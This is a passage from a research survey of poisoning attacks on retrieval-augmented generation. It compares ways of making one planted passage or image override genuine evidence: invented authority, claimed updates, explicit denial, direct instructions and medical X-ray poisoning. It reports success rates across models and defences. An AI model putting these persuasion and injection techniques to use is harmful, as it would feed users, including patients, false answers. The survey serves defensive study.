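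Models resisted the false sentence more when the conversation already contained their own answer. It then changed Claude's answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5's 84.0% of the time. In this setting, GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of questions about the most obscure subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, but on only 71.0% of those about the most popular.

The instruction made a much larger difference. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata compared telling the models to use only the document with telling them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence every time. With the second, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, while the open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 50.6% and 70.8% of the time. The commercial models could evidently recall many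 of the right answers but followed the document because the prompt seemed to call for it. Telling models to rely on their own knowledge is not a complete remedy, because they would then also disregard genuine updates.

How the false text is written matters too. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the false text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence. The 2021 study swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest still fitted the original name, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not compare the two kinds of passage directly. *Task Matters* (2025) offers some support, since models in that study did better on tasks that called for their own knowledge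 when the false context was less plausible.

Findings are less consistent on which facts are hardest to override. A keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted persuasion better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, found that popularity predicted resistance and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. The questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, for which edit counts may reveal little.

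### Five ways to make one passage persuasive

Attackers who plant only one passage have tried several ways of giving it more weight than the genuine ones around it.

The simplest approach is bare assertion, in which the passage states the false answer as fact. PoisonedRAG's passages do this, although the original attack planted five per question.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, makes a false answer look authoritative by attributing it to a suitable institution and giving it a recent date. The planted passage also covers every person, place and relationship in the question, so it appears to answer the whole question, while a genuine passage may cover only part of it.

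The study tested the effect of authority on facts the model already knew, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. It assumed that later GPT models could answer them too. It also varied the share of correct documents in the collection. The table gives the attack success rate for plain false documents, and then for the same documents with authority added.

| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
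|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% / 71.7% | 41.1% / 55.4% | 17.9% / 55.5% |
| 67% | 14.5% / 52.1% | 16.2% / 40.2% | 7.6% / 43.5% |
| 75% | 7.6% / 47.0% | 16.8% / 42.9% | 2.5% / 46.1% |

GPT-4o resisted the plain false documents best, but it lost most of this advantage when the documents cited an authority. The plain versions were genuine documents with the answer swapped, and Longpre and colleagues found that models often resist such text. The versions citing an authority may therefore have succeeded more often partly because they added fluent text supporting the false answer, regardless of whom they cited.

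A third strategy is to present the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an attack of this kind, CorruptRAG, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. With one planted passage per question, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four GPT models and three datasets. In the same tests, an attack that simply asserted the false answer, without access to the retriever, succeeded on 52% to 83%.

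*DenialRAG* tests explicit denial with a passage that names the correct answer, calls it a mistake and gives a reason why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong. The study describes previous attacks as avoiding the correct answer or treating it only indirectly, but CorruptRAG's passages also name it. They differ from DenialRAG's mainly in calling the answer out of date rather than mistaken. DenialRAG also borrows from AuthChain by ending its passage with an appeal to official records or an institution.

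The last strategy is to plant a direct instruction to give the target answer. This is prompt injection rather than false evidence, but it shows whether a model that resists one kind of planted text also resists another.

### Eight models compared

In August 2026, *DenialRAG* compared all five strategies on eight models, using 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The attacker planted one passage per question, and DenialRAG's own passages had at most 100 words. The retriever, Contriever, passed five texts to the generator. The study kept only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, and scored responses by string match. The table shows the average attack success rate across the three datasets.

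| Generator | Bare assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
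| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

No strategy worked best on every model. Direct instructions succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2, depending on the dataset, but on only 34% to 43% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. Explicit denial was the most effective strategy on Mistral-7B and one of the weakest on GPT-5.5. A study that tested only one of these strategies could therefore rank the models very differently from a study that tested another.

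GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, showed the largest difference between types of false passage. Passages that simply asserted the false answer succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions, and those that cited an invented authority or explicitly denied the genuine answer succeeded about as often. Passages that presented the genuine information as out of date succeeded on 69% to 91%.

The explanation in *DenialRAG* is that a model can check a flat contradiction against its own knowledge, while an update might concern something that happened after its training. This fits the overall pattern but probably isn't the whole reason. Many HotpotQA questions are about settled matters, such as where someone was born, yet GPT-5.5 followed the claimed update most often on that dataset. It may have treated the update as a correction to the record, even where the fact could not have changed.

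GPT-5.5's resistance to bare assertion also seems to depend heavily on the genuine passages. In Jeripity Venkata's test, where the false sentence was the only context, the model followed it 98.4% of the time. The two studies used different questions and instructions, so the comparison is rough. Some older models were easily misled even with genuine passages. In *DenialRAG*, the attack succeeded on 87% of Natural Questions items for Mistral-7B and 86% for Llama 3.1 8B when the denial passage was the only context, and on 89% and 88% when four genuine passages were added.

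### Are newer models harder to mislead?

*DenialRAG* divides its models into a cheaper group (the first four in the table) and a frontier group (the last four). Average success was lower in the frontier group for every strategy. The gap was 30 points for explicit denial, 25 for invented authority and 20 for direct instructions, but only 12 points each for bare assertion and the claimed update. These gaps do not show a trend over time, because the frontier group includes GPT-4o, from 2024, and the cheaper group includes the more recent GPT-5-mini.

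The three larger OpenAI models don't show steady progress either. All five strategies worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o, and then less well on GPT-5.5. The first of these changes is uncertain because other studies found GPT-4o much easier to mislead:

| Strategy against GPT-4o | In the study that introduced it | In *DenialRAG* |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 81% to 88% | 38% to 67% |
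| Claimed update, fluent version | 85% to 89% | 36% to 57% |

Replication didn't lower the results equally on every model. Invented authority succeeded on 76% to 85% of questions with Llama 3 8B in the original study and on 75% to 83% with Llama 3.1 8B in *DenialRAG*. Something specific to GPT-4o, such as the version used or its response to the prompt, may explain the gap. If the original figures are right, a claimed update misled GPT-4o about as often as GPT-5.2. Comparisons between strategies on the same model are more reliable, since the passages were tested with the same questions and retriever.

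An independent experiment supports one of these comparisons. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 921 Natural Questions items with one planted passage and ten retrieved texts. Among cases where the search returned the planted passage and the model had been right before the attack, passages that simply contradicted the correct answer succeeded 49.3% of the time, and passages that claimed to update it succeeded 81.9% of the time. *DenialRAG* had reported 50% and 83% for the same model and dataset.

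Before these exclusions, the success rates were 32.8% for the contradiction and 83.0% for the update. The update had two advantages. Its passage included the question, so the search nearly always returned it, while the contradiction was retrieved only about 61.5% of the time. It also had more persuasive wording. Korn separated these effects by looking at Q, the set of questions for which the search returned both passages in their respective runs:

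wording effect = ASR(update on Q) − ASR(contradiction on Q) = 32.2 points

retrieval effect = (83.0 − 32.8) − 32.2 = 18.0 points

Wording therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gap. With both advantages, the update rarely did worse than the contradiction. Only the update succeeded on 472 of the 921 questions, and only the contradiction succeeded on 10.

How a system uses its model can matter as much as the choice of model. Korn also tested GPT-5-mini in two other kinds of system. In an agent that could search repeatedly and open individual documents, the update succeeded on 43.8% of the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, about half the rate in the basic system. In a "recursive language model", which writes code to sift and compare passages, the update succeeded on 24.4%. All three systems were about 92% accurate without an attack. The recursive system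 typically worked with about 2,600 passages instead of ten, so its resistance may come from the amount of genuine evidence, the way it compares passages, or both. It also took about twelve times as long as the basic system.

### What the denial contributes

*DenialRAG* also removed parts of its passage in turn, using Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The averages over these four models were:

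| Version of the passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
| Correct answer not named | 70.8% | 70.2% | 58.5% |
| No denial | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |

Removing the denial of the correct answer lowered success by 17.1 points on average, more than any other change. A one-sentence denial kept most of the effect, and leaving the correct answer unnamed lowered success by about 9 points. For these models, explicitly rejecting the correct answer evidently helped the attack more than the reminder of it hurt, though earlier attackers might have expected the opposite because naming the answer could remind the model of it.

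The ablation did not include GPT-5.5, and the main comparison suggests that its result would not hold for that model. With GPT-5.5, the complete denial passage succeeded on 44%, 44% and 31% of the questions in the three datasets, and bare assertion succeeded on 46%, 46% and 30%. The passages also differ in other ways, but the denial had no visible benefit.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which can help it detect disagreements between its sources. Korn ran one such model, GPT-5-mini, at its default, medium level of reasoning. The claimed update still succeeded more than four times in five in the basic system, so this amount of reasoning is not enough protection by itself.

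In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, a standard one and one trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They planted one passage for each of 100 questions and gave the generator five texts per question. Their own attack, also called AdversarialCoT, writes the false evidence as a chain of reasoning like the target model's. The attacker can query the system, see its reasoning and revise the passage up to three times.

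| Planted passage | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the false answer | 32% | 24% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 34% | 25% |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore the other texts | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG passage | 58% | 51% |
| Imitated reasoning, first version | 53% | 56% |
| Imitated reasoning, after revision | 72% | 74% |

The reasoning model was much less likely to follow the stronger instruction. It was only slightly less likely to accept a PoisonedRAG passage, and with 100 questions that 7-point difference could be chance. It had no advantage against imitated reasoning. Song and colleagues revised only their own passages, so the table doesn't show how well the other attacks would do with the same feedback. The two models' training also differed in ways other than reasoning. After revision, the attack succeeded on 71% to 80% of questions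 with the larger reasoning model Qwen3, and on 52% to 71% with GLM4.5.

Not all reasoning models resist instructions. In *DenialRAG*, direct instructions succeeded on 84% to 90% of questions with GPT-5-mini, far more often than with the standard model in Song and colleagues' test.

Other work compares the same model with and without reasoning, but on material that wasn't written to deceive. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) found that reasoning spoiled some answers but corrected more. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than the standard version at answering from several documents. In 38.4% of the cases where the reasoning version did better, the standard version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. A system needs that skill to resist a planted passage, but the percentage covers only cases that reasoning improved,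 so it doesn't show how often reasoning resolves a conflict correctly.

A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it accepted a false document. In a second study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata collected 71 cases in which a model followed a false statement under one instruction and rejected it under another. After removing phrases that only named the source, the study found an average cosine similarity of 0.784 between the embeddings of the two explanations, compared with 0.817 for pairs in which the model gave the same answer both times. In one example, Claude listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer before accepting the false claim that he was a politician and before rejecting it.

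In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used their own questions from psychology, economics and health, along with two existing sets of conflicting documents. They kept only questions that all five models could reliably answer, then added a document supporting a wrong option. On every question set except one of the existing ones, the models chose the wrong option in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to the right answer most often.

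Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. For Gemini and two open models, the conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning than in the explanation given to the user. In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to be correct, but some, especially from Gemini and Qwen, still gave the false answer.

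Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks based on false documents. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused tasks where an error could do serious harm, while GPT-5.4 more often did the work and corrected the false claim. These tests used one document at a time, with no search and no competing genuine passages. Both models' makers now have stronger models.

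## Which features of the corpus and the search hold success down?

In a working system, a planted entry shares the generator's context with whatever else the search returns. The amount of genuine evidence that appears alongside it depends on how many items the system retrieves, how many entries the attacker planted, and how much relevant material the corpus holds.

### Filling the context

Liu and colleagues varied the number of image-text pairs they planted for each InfoSeek question and k, the number of pairs the search passes to the generator. With five planted pairs and k no higher than five, planted pairs could fill every place. The dirty-label attack, which copies the user's photograph, succeeded nearly every time, and the clean-label attack, which uses a generated picture with adjusted pixels, succeeded about 90% of the time. When k exceeded five, at least k − 5 places went to genuine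 pairs. Clean-label success dropped sharply, but dirty-label success stayed above 80%. With ten planted pairs, both attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time at every k they tested.

Their explanation is that a clean-label picture looks quite different from genuine pictures of the object, so a generator that receives both can tell which entries fit the user's photograph. The generator can't rely on this difference when the attack uses a copied photograph.

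In another experiment, they computed a hash (a short code that in practice matches only for identical files) for every image in the corpus and deleted the repeats. All five dirty-label entries for a question carry the same photograph, so only one survived. The search still returned it for every question, along with two genuine entries. The attack success rate fell from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN.

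The search always retrieved the surviving entry, so the whole loss must have occurred in the generator. Correct answers rose from 2% to 42% on InfoSeek but only from 2% to 12% on OVEN. The genuine entries on OVEN may have been less useful, since the same generator had answered 82% of the OVEN questions correctly before the attack, compared with 96% on InfoSeek. Each dataset had 50 questions, so the gap between 54% and 78% is 12 questions. Deleting duplicates did not affect the clean-label attack, whose pictures all differ.

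### A planted entry that the generator rarely follows

Ha and colleagues ran their localized attack on MultimodalQA and on 1,261 questions from WebQA. With white-box access to CLIP and no reranking, the planted entry reached the generator for 99.8% of the WebQA questions, but the attack success rate was only 23.0%. This is the lowest success rate for a planted entry that the search almost always returned. They attribute it to the generator receiving two entries on WebQA, rather than one as on MultimodalQA, so a genuine entry can appear beside the false one and give the model a chance to answer correctly.

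The reported retrieval figures show that it was uncommon for a genuine entry to appear alongside the false one. After the attack, the search returned 10.9% of the genuine entries. With two genuine entries per question, that averages 0.22 per question, so a genuine entry can have accompanied the false one on at most about 22% of the questions. The attack failed on about 77%. Even if it failed every time a genuine entry appeared, more than half of all questions would still be failures with no genuine entry in the context.

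A second result from the same system counts against the explanation. In the untargeted attack with access to every component, a single planted entry left 44.9% of the genuine entries in the results, or about 0.9 per question, yet accuracy with LLaVA fell to 0.4%. This attack was stronger because Ha and colleagues had optimised the entry against the generator, but retrieving a genuine entry alongside the planted one evidently does not guarantee a correct answer.

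The generator's ability to use any context may matter more. The next table compares accuracy before the attack with the results of the localized attack, again without reranking. In the last two columns, the first figure is the share of questions for which the search returned the planted entry, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Dataset and generator | Accuracy before the attack | Black-box | White-box access to CLIP |
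|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, LLaVA | 59.2% | 36.0% / 22.4% | 88.8% / 56.8% |
| MultimodalQA, Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.0% | 36.0% / 26.4% | 88.8% / 55.2% |
| WebQA, LLaVA | 26.0% | 58.1% / 19.4% | 99.8% / 23.0% |
| WebQA, Qwen-VL-Chat | 21.3% | 58.1% / 18.3% | 99.8% / 19.1% |

In every row, the white-box attack succeeded almost as often as the system had answered correctly from genuine evidence. On WebQA, both rates were low. Before the attack, the search found 60.3% of the genuine entries, but LLaVA's accuracy was only 26.0%. Its accuracy was still 13.4% after the untargeted attack with five entries pushed every genuine entry out of the search results, so genuine evidence had added only about 13 points. If true entries improve LLaVA's answers so little, false ones are unlikely to influence them much more. Many WebQA questions also need two pictures, and a single false entry may answer only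 half of such a question.

The 23.0% may even overstate the effect of the planted entry. White-box access raised retrieval on WebQA by 42 points but success by only 3.6 points with LLaVA and 0.8 with Qwen-VL-Chat. Suppose the entry was equally persuasive in both versions whenever the search returned it. Then, with q for the success rate when the search missed it,

0.194 = 0.581 × 0.230 + 0.419 × q, so q ≈ 0.14

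for LLaVA, and by the same sum q is about 0.17 for Qwen-VL-Chat. On that assumption, the planted entry added only about 9 points with LLaVA and 2 with Qwen-VL-Chat, and the rest was accidental agreement with the target answer. Accidents are plausible here, because WebQA scores an answer by its overlap with key terms and many of its answers are easy to guess. The WebQA result is thus weak evidence that a second place in the context protects a system.

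### Competing texts that contain the answer

A cleaner test of competition is to add genuine evidence to the corpus without changing the system. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which compares 13 attacks and 7 defences. Seven of the attacks aim for a chosen wrong answer, and six try to make the system refuse to answer. They ran all 13 attacks on five question datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ) and two expanded variants of each, with Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o-mini as the generator and five texts in the context.

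To make the variants, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new texts supporting the correct answer to each of the 100 target questions, 5 per question for the medium variant and 30 for the large one. They then put the target question at the start of each text, as PoisonedRAG does to get false texts retrieved. The additions barely enlarged the corpora. The one for Natural Questions grew from 2,681,468 texts to 2,681,968 in the medium variant (about 0.02%) and 2,684,468 in the large one (about 0.1%).

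The effect was still large. The table gives averages over the five datasets for five of the targeted attacks. The first figure is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of the context that planted texts filled.

| Attack | Original corpora | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 correct texts added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 76% / 96% | 23% / 50% | 6% / 20% |
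| PoisonedRAG, white-box access to the retriever | 76% / 94% | 24% / 49% | 10% / 22% |
| Direct instruction | 95% / 92% | 21% / 19% | 7% / 6% |
| Claimed update, fixed template (CorruptRAG) | 90% / 86% | 11% / 6% | 1% / 1% |
| Claimed update, fluent version (CorruptRAG) | 94% / 97% | 55% / 50% | 25% / 26% |

PoisonedRAG's starting success rate is lower here than in Zou and colleagues' experiments, partly because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the false texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, the success rate on Natural Questions rose from 62% to 84%.

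The attacks failed at different points. Direct instructions and the template version of CorruptRAG mostly dropped out of the search results, and with five correct texts added they filled only 19% and 6% of the context. PoisonedRAG's texts still filled half of the context, but its success rate fell by more than two-thirds. The fluent version of CorruptRAG also filled half but succeeded more than twice as often as PoisonedRAG, so better wording still helped when the false text had strong competition.

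PoisonedRAG's losses also help to explain why two or three false texts among five misled PaLM 2 on most questions in Zou and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most target questions in the original Natural Questions corpus, only one of the top five texts supported the correct answer. The expanded corpora supplied more. When the split between planted and genuine texts was similar but the genuine texts stated the answer, PoisonedRAG succeeded only 23% of the time. This comparison is rough because the generators differ and an average share of one half can include some questions with five false texts and others with none.

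The same pattern appeared when Zhang and colleagues retrieved between 5 and 30 texts instead of a fixed five. On the original Natural Questions corpus, most attacks stayed about as effective because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded corpora, retrieving more texts brought in more planted ones but generally did not raise success, because it also brought in more correct ones. The exceptions were the two versions of CorruptRAG, which succeeded more often in the medium variant when more texts were retrieved. Retrieving more texts therefore protects a system only if the corpus contains other relevant texts.

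In Zhang and colleagues' corpora, 500 relevant texts reduced attack success far more than millions of other texts had. This limits what one can conclude from corpus size alone, as in Liang and colleagues' tests with up to 30,000 mostly unrelated photographs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that enriching a corpus with correct material is a simple, passive form of protection. Their version, though, requires knowing in advance which questions someone will attack, how users will word them and what the right answers are. Ordinary web pages about a well-covered fact don't begin with the user's question, as the added texts did, so they would probably compete less strongly. The experiment is more useful for judging which questions are vulnerable. A question that many independent pages answer clearly should be harder to attack than one that a single page answers, even in the same corpus.

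### Subject matter

A planted text can also face little competition because the rest of the corpus is about something else. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) compared a corpus of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum, with one of 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset. Unlike the attacks in the other studies, this one plants two documents that are supposed to turn up together, and it aims to get unsafe security advice into an answer. Thornton counts an attack as successful if the search returns both documents for the target question and they appear for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless questions. The second condition is meant to represent stealth.

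In a pilot with nine attacks on each corpus and ten documents retrieved per question, the search returned both planted documents in four attacks on the security forum and all nine on Wikipedia. None of the Wikipedia attacks counted as a success, because the planted documents also turned up for too many harmless questions and so failed the stealth condition. In a larger test of 25 attacks, the search again returned both documents every time, and no attack met the stealth condition.

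The "0% success" on Wikipedia means that the planted documents failed to stay hidden. An encyclopedia has few articles about bypassing a login system, so the planted documents were probably the closest match for almost any question about security. Appearing too often may expose them to a monitor, but it doesn't stop them from reaching the generator. Thornton concludes that the Wikipedia corpus is itself the defence, but the retrieval figures suggest that it helps an attacker who wants to spread a false answer, because the retriever will easily find a planted text on a subject the corpus barely covers.

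An attack built for one system can fail on another. In a small test on a network security company's documentation, planted documents built for other corpora never appeared in the results, while those built with the company system's own embedding model ranked first or second. The test covered only three scenarios, and the embedding model changed along with the corpus, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the subject matter.

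### How the search computes its score

Thornton also changed the search itself. BM25, a standard method of keyword search, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare ones. A hybrid search combines this score with the similarity of the embeddings:

score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

Here v is the embedding similarity and b the BM25 score for question q and document d, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α sets the balance between them. Searching the full security forum with embeddings alone returned both planted documents in the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). The hybrid search never returned both in the top five, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

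Retrieval fell from 38% to 0%, probably because these attackers had used gradients to move a document close to the question in the embedding space, which doesn't ensure that the two share any words. By Thornton's full definition of success, which includes stealth, only 3 of the 50 attacks had succeeded even against the embedding search.

When the attacker optimised for both scores, the hybrid search returned both planted documents in all 25 attacks, and 20% to 44% of the attacks also met the stealth condition, depending on α. These rates are higher than the 6% against embeddings alone, so they don't support Thornton's claim that a hybrid search makes attacks harder even for an attacker who prepares for it. But the joint attack was tested on a sample of 2,000 forum documents, where the planted documents had much less competition than in the full 67,941 used for the original attack.

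Thornton did not test passages that repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's do. Such a passage contains every word the user typed, so BM25 should rank it high as well. Hybrid search is more promising against gradient-optimized text than against plain false statements about the question's subject. It also made no difference on Wikipedia, where the search returned both planted documents every time at every setting of α, presumably because few other articles contained the right words.

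The choice between cosine similarity and the dot product can matter just as much for attacks that use gradients. The dot product also depends on the length of a text's embedding, so an attacker can raise the text's score without bringing its embedding closer in direction to the question's. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks that try to make a system refuse every question containing a certain trigger word. On Natural Questions, one attack succeeded 35% of the time under cosine similarity and 81% under the dot product, and the other succeeded 0% and 97% of the time. Neither attack is designed to produce a chosen false answer, but targeted attackers with access to the retriever can exploit the same weakness.

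Some systems avoid part of the problem by searching less often. FLARE, one of six more elaborate designs in the benchmark, first lets the model answer alone and searches only if the model assigns a low probability to its own words. Attacks were markedly less successful against it. However, this protects only questions on which the model is confident, not those about the obscure or recent facts that developers add a search for.

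### Questions the attacker cannot predict

All the targeted attacks above start from the exact question, but their success usually falls only slightly when users reword it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five new versions of each question without changing the user's photograph. Dirty-label success fell from 98% to 95% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 95% on OVEN. Clean-label success fell from 94% to 74% on InfoSeek but by only one point on OVEN. Some developers deliberately reword questions as a defence. Zhang and colleagues found that this left the success of PoisonedRAG, a text attack, unchanged at 62% on Natural Questions.

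A conversation changes the question more. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five-turn dialogues that lead up to each target question. The last turn asks the question in new words, with pronouns in place of names mentioned earlier, and the system rewrites that turn as a complete question before it searches. The attacks became less effective, which the researchers attribute to the rewriting. The earlier turns may also have weakened the attacks, because the model that wrote the dialogues had the correct answer and could have included parts of it in those turns.

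An attacker who doesn't know the question has to plant entries that suit many questions. Medical image collections are a natural target because chest X-rays look much alike. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces M3Att, an attack on systems that compare a patient's image with a library of earlier images. These systems pass the best match and its report to a vision-language model.

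The X-rays in the library are so alike that any new one has many close neighbours there, and a planted image has to outrank many genuine ones. The likeness also helps the attacker, because the images fall into a limited number of dense groups, and an entry near the middle of a group is close to many future patients' X-rays. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a sample of images like those in the library. They sort the sample into 40 groups and average the embeddings of the most typical images in each. For every group, they then make small pixel changes to one image so that its embedding moves toward that average, as the class version of PoisonedEye does for types of scene. The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of the library.

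An attacker who doesn't know the question also can't choose a wrong answer to it. M3Att instead alters the report that comes with each planted image, keeping the changes within the range of ordinary clinical disagreement because models tend to correct blatant medical errors. M3Att's success is measured by how far the system's performance falls, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those of the targeted attacks.

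When CLIP was the retriever on one collection of chest X-rays, a planted entry ranked first for 32.6% of the test images, in the top three for 60.7% and in the top five for 75.9%. But the average loss of performance over all models and tasks was only 8.78%. The table shows part of the reason, using results with GPT-5 as the generator and one retrieved entry. Scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers, and the first two columns are averages over two retrievers.

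| Task | No attack | Attack, all questions | Attack, planted entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on chest X-rays, IU-XRay | 93.9 | 92.8 | 87.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions on chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| Classifying tissue samples, CRC100k | 92.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Classifying tissue samples, MHIST | 69.2 | 48.8 | 30.0 |
| Classifying tissue samples, PCam | 37.2 | 32.0 | 1.0 |

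On CRC100k, GPT-5 did no better than chance once it had received a planted entry. Its overall score fell by about a fifth, which implies that the search returned a planted entry for at most about a fifth of the images, so retrieval was the main limit there. On IU-XRay, GPT-5 kept most of its accuracy even when it received the false report. It had scored 88.3 on those questions without retrieval, compared with 45.4 on CRC100k, so it could fall back on what it already knew. The last column probably overstates the damage somewhat, because it has no unattacked score for the same questions, and the images for which a planted entry ranked first may have been harder to begin with.

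Passing on five entries instead of one would expose more patients to a planted report, but up to four genuine reports would accompany it. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on answers only with a single entry, so it is unclear whether the planted report or the genuine ones would influence the answer more. Their attacker doesn't know the questions but has a sample that resembles both the library and the test images, which come from the same datasets. In a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the sample, the group averages would fit less well, and fewer of the planted images would rank first.

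## How far do defences cut success, and at what cost?

Planted entries sometimes fail because the corpus holds better evidence, but developers can also defend against them. They can check entries before storing them, reword the question before the search, filter the search results, have the model answer from each result separately, or compare the results with what the model learned in training. Each defence has drawbacks, which may include rejecting genuine entries, giving worse answers to questions that nobody has attacked, or needing many more calls to the model.

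### Checking entries before storing them

Screening runs once per entry, so users don't have to wait for it. For images, it has caught very little so far.

Ha and colleagues tested two detectors on their planted image-caption pairs, setting both to flag 5% of genuine entries. The first flags a pair if the picture and caption lie far apart in CLIP's embedding space, a common check in building image-text datasets. It caught none of the planted entries, while flagging at random would have caught about 5%. Every planted pair therefore matched better than the worst-matched 5% of genuine pairs. This is unsurprising for the localized attack, in which the attacker generates the picture from the caption.

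The second detector flags an entry if a language model finds its text improbable or if "feature squeezing" suggests that someone has altered the pixels. Feature squeezing blurs the picture or reduces its range of colours and checks whether a model's output changes much, since small adversarial changes often don't survive this. The detector caught 10.4% of the black-box entries and 7.2% of those with adjusted pixels. For the two untargeted attacks, the rates were 3.2% and 4.0%, no better than chance. The black-box pictures contain no pixel adjustments for feature squeezing to find. When Ha and colleagues used feature squeezing alone with a looser threshold, it flagged 44.8% of both the black-box entries and the clean ones.

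Liang and colleagues screened 180 of their edited pictures with TruFor, a detector of image forgeries. It blocked seven of them (3.9%), and the average score was 0.11, below the threshold of 0.5. They also had GPT-5.4 caption each picture, then ran the captions through a filter for malicious instructions and a fact-checker with web access. These text checks blocked 22.8% of the pictures, but some of those may have been false alarms, because many captions leave out the edited detail.

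The same text checks blocked all PoisonedEye entries, which contained an instruction in this test, and many entries that stated a false claim in text. Text screening is therefore more useful when the attacker has to state the false claim in text.

### Rewording the question

A planted text often copies the user's question, so some developers have a language model paraphrase the question before the search. *DenialRAG* tested this defence and four others on six models, with one planted passage among five retrieved texts. Of the other four, TrustRAG filters the retrieved texts, RobustRAG isolates them, and InstructRAG and AstuteRAG have the model judge them. The next table gives the attack success rate for each model, averaged over the study's five kinds of planted passage and three datasets.

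| Generator | No defence | Paraphrase | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 68% | 58% | 23% | 70% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 70% | 58% | 26% | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 72% | 57% | 18% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 65% | 53% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 70% | 57% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 42% | 33% | 9% | 17% | 43% |
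| All six | 69% | 65% | 53% | 19% | 38% | 37% |

Paraphrasing lowered the average by only 4 points, because a reworded question stays close to the planted passage. It also did little against image attacks. In Ha and colleagues' system without reranking, the white-box attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 51.2% with paraphrasing, while the black-box attack's rose from 22.4% to 24.8%.

### Filtering what the search returns

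A passage that copies the question usually scores far higher in retrieval than any genuine text, so unusual scores may reveal an attack. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that refuse to answer when the retrieval scores have an unusual gap between them or an unusually wide spread. They set the thresholds so that the detectors would refuse about 1% of questions on a clean corpus.

On HotpotQA, both detectors caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the target answer when each question had one planted passage, but none of 96 when it had five. On Natural Questions, one detector caught 32 of 64 such responses with one planted passage and the other caught 36, while both caught 1 of 92 with five. Equalising the length limits for planted and genuine texts, or switching to cosine similarity, did not change the pattern on HotpotQA.

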